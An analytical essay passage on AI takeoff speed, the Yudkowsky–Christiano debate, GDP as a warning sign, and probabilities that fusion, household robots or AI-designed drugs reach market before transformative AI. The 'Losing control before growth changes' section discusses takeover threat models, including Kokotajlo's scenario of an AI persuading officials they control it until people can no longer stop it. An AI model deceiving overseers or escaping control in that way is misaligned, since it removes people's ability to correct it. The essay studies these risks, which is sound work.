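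Christiano first objects to the idea that a world-changing prototype could appear without profitable predecessors. Suppose somebody can raise $10 billion to train a system that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would have been worth raising $5 billion to train a system that could transform the world but not take it over, and earning enormous profits for half a year. Investors look for such opportunities, so someone would probably have taken this one.

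Yudkowsky answers that half the money or 95 per cent of the ideas does not necessarily produce even a tenth of the effect. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower than their first successful one. He also thinks that large industries often overlook the approach that turns out to matter, so trillions of dollars could go into AI while a small team builds the decisive system using a method that others have neglected.

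Christiano considers nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible precedent, and even they don't quite fit. By his estimates, the United States accounted for about 35 per cent of world spending on munitions during the war, and the Manhattan Project took a couple of per cent of the American total. It took several more years and a lot more money to make the bomb a much cheaper way to destroy things than conventional weapons. He thinks an invention usually starts small and becomes important only as an industry grows around it.

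They also disagreed about the game of Go. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero was five years ahead of the previous trend in computer Go, then raised this to ten after working through the numbers. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had spent on Go programs before DeepMind. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that such jumps should become rarer as companies spend more on AI. But it also implies that a well-funded team can jump ten years ahead of the trend in a field that others have neglected.

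The examples that support Yudkowsky's view are good evidence that a prototype can appear suddenly, but much weaker evidence about GDP. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and aviation took decades to become a large industry. A surprising prototype normally goes through the same slow stages as any other product, unless it can take the resources it needs without selling anything.

### Whether regulation blocks most of the economy

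Carl Shulman rejected what he called the "regulation strangles all big GDP boosts" story. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* discusses the American economy sector by sector, using official figures from 2021. Shulman found large parts of it where firms could use much more automation under existing law.

| Sector | Size, according to Shulman | Why he thinks automation could spread |
|---|---|---|
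| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | The law allows robotic factories, and firms can build them in friendly places |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI could do much of the sales and management |
| Restaurants, grocery shops and hotels | About $1 trillion | AI could take orders and track stock, which is worth hundreds of billions |
| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Almost nobody regulates how firms write it |
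| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | The limit is what robots can do |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators want cars that are as safe as human drivers |
| Construction | Hundreds of billions | Firms could do the work they already have permission for more cheaply |
| Farm machinery and food processing | No figure | The law allows software to run the machines |
| Sales and marketing | Large, but no figure | There is little regulation |
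| Medicine and law | No figure | A licensed professional could pass on the machine's advice |

Shulman thought that large numbers of very capable and charismatic chatbots would be enough to more than double GDP. The chatbots could sell things, give advice and coach people through manual work they had never learned. He expected this even after allowing for Baumol's effect, in which the slowest sectors hold back overall growth.

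Yudkowsky objected to this style of reasoning in general, rather than going through the list sector by sector. He said it makes many errors when he applies it to the recent past. In early 2020, for example, it would have predicted that some country would let companies build factories for messenger RNA vaccines well before American regulators approved the vaccines, and that individuals and a few governments would pay high prices for early doses. He compared Shulman's prediction to a recipe that leaves out "how many teaspoons of disaster to add", meaning that it didn't specify how much would go wrong.

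Shulman replied that medicines are among the most regulated tenth of the economy, and that governments approved the vaccines far faster than usual. He had bet correctly on the fast approval, but had lost a bet that the United States would control the pandemic. He also argued that historical growth figures already include the effects of the usual amount of disaster. If past technologies raised output despite ordinary stupidity, the forecast for AI should be reduced by a similar proportion, and he thought the remaining effect would still be very large.

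Yudkowsky also asked why nobody had built new cities for self-driving cars that could handle 99 per cent of situations, with fences and gates to keep everything else off the roads. He suggested that cheaper warehouses would soon stop helping, because a 90 per cent fall in warehouse costs doesn't by itself let Amazon ship ten times as many parcels. Shulman answered that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had a lot of the market to win.

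Cotra and Christiano made a related point in the discussion recorded by Christiano and colleagues. Christiano expected a boom to start with chips, data centres, solar panels, robots and the factories that make them. He thought nobody's view implied that it would start with houses or healthcare, the examples Yudkowsky kept returning to. Customers never see most of the work in these industries, and regulators seldom stop a company from improving it. Google, for example, was already using machine learning to share work among its own chips. Yudkowsky did not think this could have a large effect, but he admitted much better coding software might. He doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise world output much, though he was less sure of that.

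Shulman's list shows that automation would often be legal, but not how quickly it would happen. Suppose the sectors with dollar figures came to $6 trillion, about a quarter of American GDP in 2021, and AI eventually halved their costs. By Hulten's rule, the saving would be worth about 12.5 per cent of GDP. At its peak, the increase in annual growth would be 0.9 percentage points if firms took 15 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption, and 4.6 points if they took three.

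Events since 2021 support part of each position. Engineering departments account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can classify, which fits Shulman's description of software as a large and almost unregulated market. But regulation can't explain why firms in other lightly regulated sectors have been so much slower to adopt AI. Robots still can't do many warehouse and kitchen jobs cheaply, and people who could already use AI in desk jobs often don't. Yudkowsky seems to have been right to expect long delays but too quick to blame governments for them.

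### Whether deployment speeds up by degrees

Christiano's 2018 essay argues differently against the claim about delays. Current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so at some point in between there should be AI that takes an intermediate time. The lag would then shrink over the period between current and very powerful AI.

If later AI systems spread faster, GDP growth can change before transformative AI arrives, even when the first systems spread slowly. Suppose that AI built at the start of 2030 takes five years to affect growth, and that the lag halves for each later year's systems. AI from 2031 would take two and a half years and affect growth in the middle of 2033. AI from 2032 would take 15 months and affect growth in the spring of 2033, before the 2030 systems do. If transformative AI arrives at the start of 2034, growth would change about nine months beforehand,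 whereas with a constant five-year lag it would not change until 2035. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, growth would still not change beforehand.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the lag won't shrink in this way, because it comes from laws and habits. For example, a planning officer won't approve a house faster because a more capable AI designed it. He expects the lag to disappear all at once, when an AI system no longer needs anyone's permission.

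In a later discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo offered another reason to expect gradual effects. At any stage, people will do whatever AI can't do, so each improvement should add some value. Yudkowsky agreed that this would happen, but thought it was a reason for GDP to stay on trend. Until AI can do everything, he said, it will add one new ability at a time to businesses that are otherwise run by people, and the owners will take the extra profit without trying to rebuild the whole industry.

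Ngo and Yudkowsky can both be right, because Ngo's point is about whether the effects come gradually and Yudkowsky's answer is about how large they are. In the earlier model of goods and care, each improvement in making goods raised output, but by less than the one before. AI's effect on GDP depends on how many jobs it can do before it can do them all.

So far, AI has shortened the lag to first use much more than the lag to deep use. If that continues, Christiano's intermediate period could pass without much effect on output.

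### The four-year doubling test

Christiano stated his view as a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today. He also expects a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

He calls a future that passes the test a slow takeoff. The name is misleading, because even a slow takeoff would be much faster than the industrial revolution. According to Davidson's report, the doubling of world output that ended in 1500 took 539 years. The next three took 223, 83 and 33 years, so each of those three was between 2.4 and 2.7 times as fast as the one before. No doubling since 1913 has been twice as fast as its predecessor. Going from a four-year doubling straight to a one-year doubling would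 be a fourfold change. AI Impacts, a research group, found only one plausible precedent for a change that large, around the start of farming.

In 2017 Christiano's best guess was that each doubling would take about half as long as the last. Davidson expected a couple of doublings to be three or four times as fast as the ones before them. He also thought there was more than a 20 per cent chance of a change of more than eightfold, which would be far too abrupt to pass the test.

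Yudkowsky was willing to argue that the test would fail, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. He said that nobody had described an AI that could produce 19 per cent growth without being able to end the world, and that even if one existed, the test would require four years in which no other company built something better. He complained that Christiano's essay contained no concrete picture of how this would work. He offered his own as science fiction, in which persuasive chatbots talk voters into accepting open borders and more housing.

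The test specifies the order of events but no dates, so it could still be undecided in 2060. It is also hard to pass. Ten years of growth at 8 per cent, followed by a sudden jump to 100 per cent, would fail it, although people would have had a decade of unmistakable warning. A more sensitive measure, which Davidson also uses, is how long annual growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 per cent. Apart from the rebound of 2021, world growth last exceeded 5 per cent in 2006.

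### Losing control before growth changes

Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that GDP could fail as a warning even if Yudkowsky is wrong about most of this. He focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to influence how AI turns out. That point could come when a dangerous system starts to act, or years earlier if weaker AI damages the institutions that might have stopped it.

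Kokotajlo argues that to raise GDP, people have to put AI to work in a large part of the economy, whereas an AI or the people using it only need to overcome their opponents to take control. He thinks the two events could be years apart, in either order, and that anyone who uses GDP growth as a proxy for when control is taken has to show why they would coincide.

He supports this with the history of European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Someone in 1700 who waited for growth to change before resisting would have waited too long. This shows that power can shift on a huge scale while output stays on trend. It is weak evidence of how long growth would lag behind a shift in power caused by AI, since the conquests took centuries and disease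 helped them greatly.

One of his scenarios passes Christiano's test and still ends badly. A government and a technology company pool their computers to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to replace many workers. But it is clever enough to persuade officials that they have it under control, and people soon lose any real chance of stopping it. The gradual acceleration in growth comes only after this, when falling costs let output double over four years and later within one year.

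Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because he thought companies would develop and release AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product.

Kokotajlo's argument is about the time until people lose control, whereas the rest of this discussion is about the time until transformative AI. Yudkowsky tends to treat the two as one event, because he expects the first sufficiently powerful system to kill everyone. They can come apart in several ways:

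- If people keep control of a transformative system, it will need customers and sometimes approval like any other product. GDP could then stay on trend for a while after transformative AI has arrived, on a definition based on capability.
- If a less capable AI causes a catastrophe, for example by helping someone to make a biological weapon, the catastrophe could come first and the economy could shrink.
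- If an AI takes control quietly, growth might accelerate afterwards, as in Kokotajlo's scenario.

The claim that the final system needs no customers is therefore true only if the system escapes human control. Without that claim, Yudkowsky's argument can still explain why GDP gives no warning of new capabilities, but it no longer implies that the latest prototypes will never be sold.

### How the rival expectations have fared

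Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected the near future to look fairly normal. They found one clear disagreement about AI itself. In late 2021 Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025 at 16 per cent or more. Christiano put it at less than 4 per cent, then raised his estimate to about 8 per cent after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

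In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. The result favours Yudkowsky by at least 4 to 1 on the original probabilities and by about 2 to 1 on Christiano's revised probability. At 2 to 1, someone who had trusted both men equally would now think it about 67 per cent likely that Yudkowsky had the better forecast. Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did.

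This is modest evidence that AI can improve faster than Christiano expected, which makes a short interval somewhat more plausible, but it isn't evidence that GDP will stay on trend. Christiano had said a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact, so the absence of such an impact in 2025 doesn't count against him. Shulman had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a single discovery, rather than greater spending, caused a huge jump in automated programming or in results at university-level mathematics contests. The Olympiad systems benefited from both new training methods and far more computing power, so they don't clearly meet that condition.

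Christiano did better at predicting AI's commercial growth, though he underestimated the amount of revenue. He expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries, with investment rising quickly. For the technology behind Codex, he suggested that revenue might start below $10 million a year and then double annually. At that rate, $10 million in 2022 would have grown to $160 million in 2026. Anthropic alone took in more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026, most of it from coding agents.

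His forecast was right about the direction, since AI revenue grew for several years instead of jumping from nothing to a huge industry. But it grew so much faster than he suggested that the forecast was hardly a success for careful extrapolation. Yudkowsky had said that he would not be surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. What happened fits that range, but almost anything else would too, so he deserves less credit than someone who had predicted a boom.

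Christiano expected revenue and investment eventually to reach trillions of dollars before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own view. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year at the latest rate. That is well short of trillions, but if it grows fast for a few more years, Yudkowsky would have to give up this part of his view. He could keep his conclusion about GDP if the money came mostly from a few unregulated industries. In 2021 he named coding software as one of the likelier places for a sudden rise in income.

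Christiano's trust in competition also led him to predict, wrongly, that rivals would reduce the large markup on Nvidia's AI chips, and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold while TSMC's roughly doubled. Nvidia kept a large lead even though everyone could see the profits in its market, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubts about whether heavy investment would stop one AI developer from pulling far ahead.

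GDP is still close to its trend, but this is very weak evidence for either view so far, because Christiano did not expect a boom by 2026 and Yudkowsky did not expect one at all. A better test would be the bet they discussed but never settled, on whether world output grows by 10 per cent in a single year before AI ends the world. Christiano thought that very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude recoveries from a recession, but agreed that 10 per cent growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Christiano could win such a bet in any year, but Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings, because he would win only when the world ended.

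## Estimating whether a technology will be sold before transformative AI

Nobody knows when a new technology will first go on sale or when transformative AI will arrive, so the test D + L ≤ T can only give a probability. Both periods start at the end of 2026, and transformative AI counts as having arrived once AI has transformative capabilities, whether or not anyone has deployed them widely.

### The race formula

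Suppose a device has a 30 per cent chance of first going on sale in 2028, 40 per cent in 2030 and 30 per cent in 2033. Suppose also that the chance of transformative AI not having arrived by then is 90 per cent in 2028, 75 per cent in 2030 and 50 per cent in 2033. The device wins the race with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 72 per cent. In general,

P(technology first) = Σ f(t) × S(t),

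where f(t) is the chance that the technology is first sold in year t, S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has not come by then, and the sum runs over all years. Multiplying the two is correct only if the dates are independent, meaning that learning one would tell us nothing about the other.

The sum becomes very simple if each event has the same chance of happening every year until it happens. Call the median wait for AI m_A and the median wait for the technology m_T. An event with a short median wait has a high yearly chance, in exact inverse proportion if we count time continuously. The technology's share of the two chances is then

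P(technology first) = m_A / (m_A + m_T).

If the median time until a technology is sold (m_T) is 10 years, its chance of being sold before transformative AI arrives is 33 per cent when the median time until transformative AI (m_A) is 5 years (5/15), and 71 per cent when m_A is 24 years (24/34). Both dates are so uncertain that a technology whose median date is five years later than AI's still has a one in three chance of being sold first.

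A forecaster who can't choose between two values of m_A should average the resulting probabilities, not the waits. With equal weight on 5 and 24 years, the chance is 52 per cent. Putting the average wait of 14.5 years into the formula gives 59 per cent, which is too high.

### Minimum lags, failure and faster research

A constant yearly chance is unrealistic for most technologies, because it allows a product to go on sale next month even if nobody has built the factory. Suppose instead that c years must pass before any sale is possible, and that the median wait after that is m. The technology can win only if AI does not arrive during the first c years, so

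P(technology first) = 2^(−c/m_A) × m_A / (m_A + m).

The next table applies this to three technologies that all have a median wait of ten years in total.

| Median wait for AI | No minimum, median of 10 | 3 years, then a median of 7 | 7 years, then a median of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | 8% | 4% |
| 5 years | 33% | 27% | 24% |
| 24 years | 71% | 71% | 73% |

If the median wait for AI is 24 years, AI has only an 8 per cent chance of arriving in the first three years, when the technology cannot yet be sold, and the technology's faster pace afterwards makes up for that risk. If the median wait is five years, the chance rises to 34 per cent and the faster pace doesn't compensate. Someone who expects AI soon should therefore spend most of the effort on estimating the shortest possible route to market, while for someone who expects it around 2050, the technology's median time to market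 is nearly all that matters.

Some technologies never go on sale, so the result has to be multiplied by s, the chance that this one would ever be sold given unlimited time. If s is 50 per cent, 27 per cent becomes 14 per cent and 71 per cent becomes 35 per cent. But many published forecasts already allow for failure by putting some probability on very late dates, and multiplying those by s would count the same risk twice.

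AI that isn't yet transformative might speed up research on other technologies, in which case the date a technology is first sold and the date transformative AI arrives would not be independent. Suppose such AI doubles the technology's yearly chance of being commercialised during the last two years before transformative AI arrives. With no minimum lag and m_T at 10, the chance that the technology is sold first rises from 33 to 40 per cent if m_A is 5, and from 71 to 74 per cent if m_A is 24. The increase is larger when transformative AI is expected sooner because those two years are then a larger share of the time available.

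How much AI can speed up commercialisation depends on which steps remain. For example, if a technology needs four more years of research and four of construction, and transformative AI is seven years away, the technology will be ready a year after transformative AI. If AI doubles the speed of research, the technology will be ready in six years, a year before transformative AI. But if seven of the eight years are construction, doubling the speed of research saves only six months, and the technology will still be ready after transformative AI.

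AI development can also hold back other technologies, because AI companies compete with everyone else for engineers, capital and electricity, although their demand for power has brought money into fusion. A government that slowed AI down without touching other industries would give every other technology more time to reach the market before transformative AI.

### What the newest AI forecasts date

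None of the main forecasts gives a date for transformative AI itself, so anyone using them has to guess how long before or after transformative AI the event a forecast does predict will come. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

The earliest dates are for the automated coder, which could replace an AI company's coding staff. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). By August, both dates had moved slightly earlier again. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model's probabilities were too confident,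 so he lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 per cent.

In its August update, AI Futures Project also published a simple method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and will be 20 when the automated coder arrives, and he thinks uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028. The starting value is uncertain. A METR experiment found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 requires nearly nine doublings and moves the date to the spring of 2030.

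The same forecasters use "top-expert-dominating AI" to mean a system at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It comes after the automated coder and is much closer to transformative AI. All their dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. If such a slowdown is at all likely, the true medians should be later.

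In late October 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a median date of November 2030 for the "first general AI system", with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and another quarter after October 2036. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a hard Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and reach set scores on one test of academic knowledge and one of programming. A system could do all four and still be too expensive or unreliable to transform an economy. The forecast also changes quickly. In October 2025, Metaculus listed June 2033 beside a companion question by Anthony (2020).

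These medians can't safely be added together. Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after it. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median for the first general AI. Different people answered each question, and nobody had to make the answers agree.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May, gives much later dates. It defines AGI as a system on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median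 year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had a median of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. If there is a 20 per cent chance of no agreement this century, the experts' overall probability does not reach one half until around 2058.

In the same survey, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as agriculture. This is the nearest thing to a forecast of transformative AI, which Karnofsky compares with the agricultural revolution. If the chance is the same each year, 35 per cent over 14 years implies a median wait of about 23 years. But these experts may underestimate the pace of progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent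 success rate. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

A median wait of 24 years matches the experts' date for AGI and is close to the date they imply for transformative AI. A five-year wait, ending in late 2031, puts transformative AI about a year after the Metaculus median for general AI. The three cases below use both values. A longer wait would suit a reader who thinks AGI would need another decade to become transformative.

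### Three technologies

The table gives a hopeful and a cautious set of inputs for each technology. The inputs are judgements based on the reference classes and forecasts discussed below the table, and readers can replace any of them and recalculate.

| Event | Minimum wait | Further median wait | Chance of ever succeeding | Wins if m_A is 5 | Wins if m_A is 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion electricity on the grid, hopeful | 4 years | 6 years | 90% | 23% | 64% |
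| Fusion electricity on the grid, cautious | 6 years | 14 years | 80% | 9% | 42% |
| Humanoid robot that does household chores unaided, hopeful | 2 years | 3 years | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| Humanoid robot that does household chores unaided, cautious | 4 years | 7 years | 80% | 19% | 55% |
| Rentosertib, hopeful | 3 years | none | 59% | 39% | 54% |
| Rentosertib, cautious | 4 years | none | 50% | 29% | 45% |

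#### Fusion electricity

If fusion's intended function is to generate electricity, it is still short of a full demonstration at the end of 2026. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, counts only one machine that has achieved net fusion energy, the National Ignition Facility in California. In December 2022 it got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Even this milestone was hard to define. Mati_Roy (2020), in *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?*, asked Metaculus users to predict it, and Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" in December 2022.

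Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is assembling SPARC, a machine that should produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026) reports that SPARC is nearly complete and will start up in 2027. At the beginning of 2026 the company still expected to start it that year, according to Yurman.

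If SPARC works, Commonwealth has to build its first power plant, in Virginia, which it expects to connect to the grid in the early 2030s. ABC Money's *Hyundai Motor Commonwealth Fusion Investment* (2026) puts the plant's planned output at about 400 megawatts. Google and the Italian energy company Eni have already agreed to buy more than half of its power, and Commonwealth has applied for a grid connection. Licensing is less of an obstacle than it was for NuScale, because American regulators decided in 2023 to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than like fission reactors. The company still has to show that the physics works, then build a kind of plant nobody has built before and keep it running.

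A rival, Helion, broke ground on a plant in Washington state in 2025. According to All-In Predictions (2025), Helion aims to supply Microsoft with at least 50 megawatts by 2028. The hopeful inputs in the table assume that Helion will miss that date by more than two years, because meeting it would require Helion to demonstrate net electricity and start selling it almost immediately.

In the energy supply reference class, the median time from invention to first sale was 24 years, with a range of 18 to 37. Counting 24 years from the 2022 experiment gives 2046, the median implied by the cautious inputs. Starting from SPARC would make the date later. Fission was faster. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942 and a Soviet reactor was feeding a grid by 1954, but governments funded the technology heavily because they wanted it for weapons.

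Most forecasters expect a date between the company's and the one the base rate implies. On Metaculus' *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service?* (2016), the median forecast in early 2025 was October 2040, with a 25% chance of opening before late August 2033. Prakash Sharma of the research firm Wood Mackenzie told Fortune (2025) that fusion might enter the grid in a decade but would not supply a notable share until 2050 or later.

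If transformative AI comes soon, new technologies will almost certainly not be widely used before it arrives. In early 2025, 35 forecasters on Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's energy?* (2024) gave a 12 per cent chance, even though the question allows five years in which AGI could help.

#### Household humanoid robots

Whether household humanoids have already been commercialised depends on what a buyer expects the robot to do. If it is enough that people can buy one for the home, they have been, or very nearly. The Chinese company Unitree has sold a small humanoid for about $16,000 since 2024, although its main customers are researchers. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. When NEO can't manage a chore, an employee can operate it remotely through its cameras.

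The table uses a stricter event, the regular sale of a humanoid that does ordinary chores in an unfamiliar home without remote help, reliably enough that the owner can leave it alone. In August and September 2025, another company, Figure, showed a humanoid folding laundry and loading a dishwasher by itself. If we count that as the demonstration, the range of 5 to 26 years for consumer devices gives 2030 to 2051, and the median of 12 years gives 2037. Self-driving cars, which had similar problems with rare mistakes, took 13 years. The cautious inputs therefore have a median at the end of 2037.

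A home robot's mistakes usually do less harm than a self-driving car's, but homes vary more than roads, and robots also have to handle objects. Manufacturers still have to improve reliability, collect data from real homes, cut the cost of hands and motors that wear out, and convince insurers and safety regulators that a heavy machine is safe around small children.

Some evidence supports the hopeful inputs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, they do dishes as quickly as people, and in the rapid one they can help in any home or factory in the world. A capability counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person is today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6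 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent.

They chose the scenario that best matched AI as a whole, so the 61 per cent isn't the chance they gave to fast dishwashing robots. Each scenario also covered research, programming and creative work, so robots could lag behind the rest. The scenarios describe capability and leave out any delay before sale.

Independence is least plausible for humanoids. The methods that improve language models also help robots to plan and to understand instructions, so early transformative AI would probably mean early robots too. The link is strongest under Metaculus's definition of general AI, which requires a machine that can assemble the model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so AGI in that sense could arrive before any robot can do the washing-up without help.

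#### An AI-designed drug

Patients in China can already take a drug that AI helped to find, if conditional approval counts. The FDA expects to decide on zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027. About nine in ten applications for new drugs end in approval, so its chance of being sold before transformative AI is close to 90 per cent.

The simple formula would do badly here. With m_A at 5, it gives transformative AI a 3 per cent chance of arriving by the end of March 2027, which is hard to believe when companies still need months to train, test and release a model. AI has a minimum lag too. Halstead sets a minimum gap of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations. For any technology within about a year of sale, estimating S(t) directly is better than using a constant yearly chance.

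Rentosertib fits the phrase "AI-designed" better. Its remaining steps are the Phase 3 trial, the analysis and the regulator's review. Its reference class is all drugs entering Phase 3, of which 50 to 59 per cent reach approval. If the trial succeeds, the approval date is fairly predictable, at three to four years from the end of 2026, so the table includes no further wait. Faster research would hardly change that date.

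These figures are for one drug. The chance is higher if any of several similar drugs would count, but if m_A is 5, drugs that enter trials from now on add very little. For example, a candidate that starts Phase 1 in 2027, with a 10 per cent chance of approval after eight years, has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching patients before transformative AI.

### GDP as another entrant

The same method can estimate whether GDP will depart from its trend before transformative AI, with a detectable change in growth in place of the first sale. Assuming independence would be a serious mistake here, since AI is meant to cause both events. It is better to measure time from the appearance of the first AI that could raise growth if people used it widely. The change in growth will be detected before transformative AI arrives if the interval between that first system and transformative AI is longer than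 the adoption lag plus the time needed to detect the change.

Suppose growth rises by three percentage points. The rise would take about a year and a half to stand out from ordinary variation. The next table assumes that the interval has the same chance of ending each year and a median length of three years, which is Davidson's estimate from the previous section.

| Adoption lag before growth rises | GDP first, if the interval has a median of 3 years | GDP first, if it has a median of 10 years |
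|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 84% |
| 3 years | 35% | 73% |
| 5 years | 22% | 64% |

If growth rose by only one percentage point, detecting this smaller effect would take nine years of data, even on the favourable assumptions used earlier. With a three-year adoption lag, the GDP signal would come first only 6 per cent of the time for the shorter interval and 44 per cent for the longer one.

Surveys suggest that most forecasters expect small effects. Karger and colleagues collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The next table shows their median forecasts for American growth, both unconditional and assuming the rapid scenario comes true by 2030.

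| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in days or months. Some definitions would already call that transformative. The economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 under this scenario is only 0.8 percentage points above their unconditional forecast, and a rise of that size would take 14 to 20 years to detect. On their forecast, transformative AI would therefore arrive well before a change in GDP growth could be detected. Yudkowsky expects the same order, but because he thinks the world will end before growth can change, whereas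 the economists expect life to go on with growth that never changes very much.

Their most common explanation was slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

The forecasters disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts, the result gave a one in ten chance that growth would average more than about 4.6 per cent in 2025–29. In the rapid scenario, that threshold rises to 6.4 per cent. For 2045–49, also in the rapid scenario, the AI experts' pooled forecast put about a tenth or more of the probability at 10 per cent growth, the highest value the calculation allowed.

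Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about growth came mostly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon AI would improve. Agreeing on the date of AGI would therefore leave most of the disagreement about GDP unresolved. However, only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours, and those who did may have unusual opinions about AI.

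The median forecast on Metaculus for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4 per cent a year, with the middle half of the probability between 3.4 and 11.6. That would be more than twice today's rate and easy to detect, but far below the 20 to 30 per cent in Cotra's definition. If the median is right, AGI would still not be transformative by that growth standard by then. Only 35 people have answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI.

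Financial markets provide indirect evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates, adjusted for inflation, would rise if investors expected transformative AI soon, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or dead. They concluded from the low rates at the time that investors did not expect it within 30 years. Higher rates would be harder to interpret, because heavy government borrowing and data centre construction can also raise them.

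### When nobody is left to collect

Metaculus users give a 1 per cent chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. This forecast is weak evidence about the risk, because forecasters lose points for a high estimate if humans survive and can't earn any if humans go extinct.

The same problem affects bets about the order of events. When Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed growth, the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't find a bet that would pay out in time, because they agreed about almost everything until shortly before the end. Shulman expected a lot of economic value to "leak out" before broadly human-level AI, which would provide some earlier evidence.

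One solution is to pay the pessimist in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can use the money before any catastrophe, and Caplan can collect if he wins because the world will still exist.

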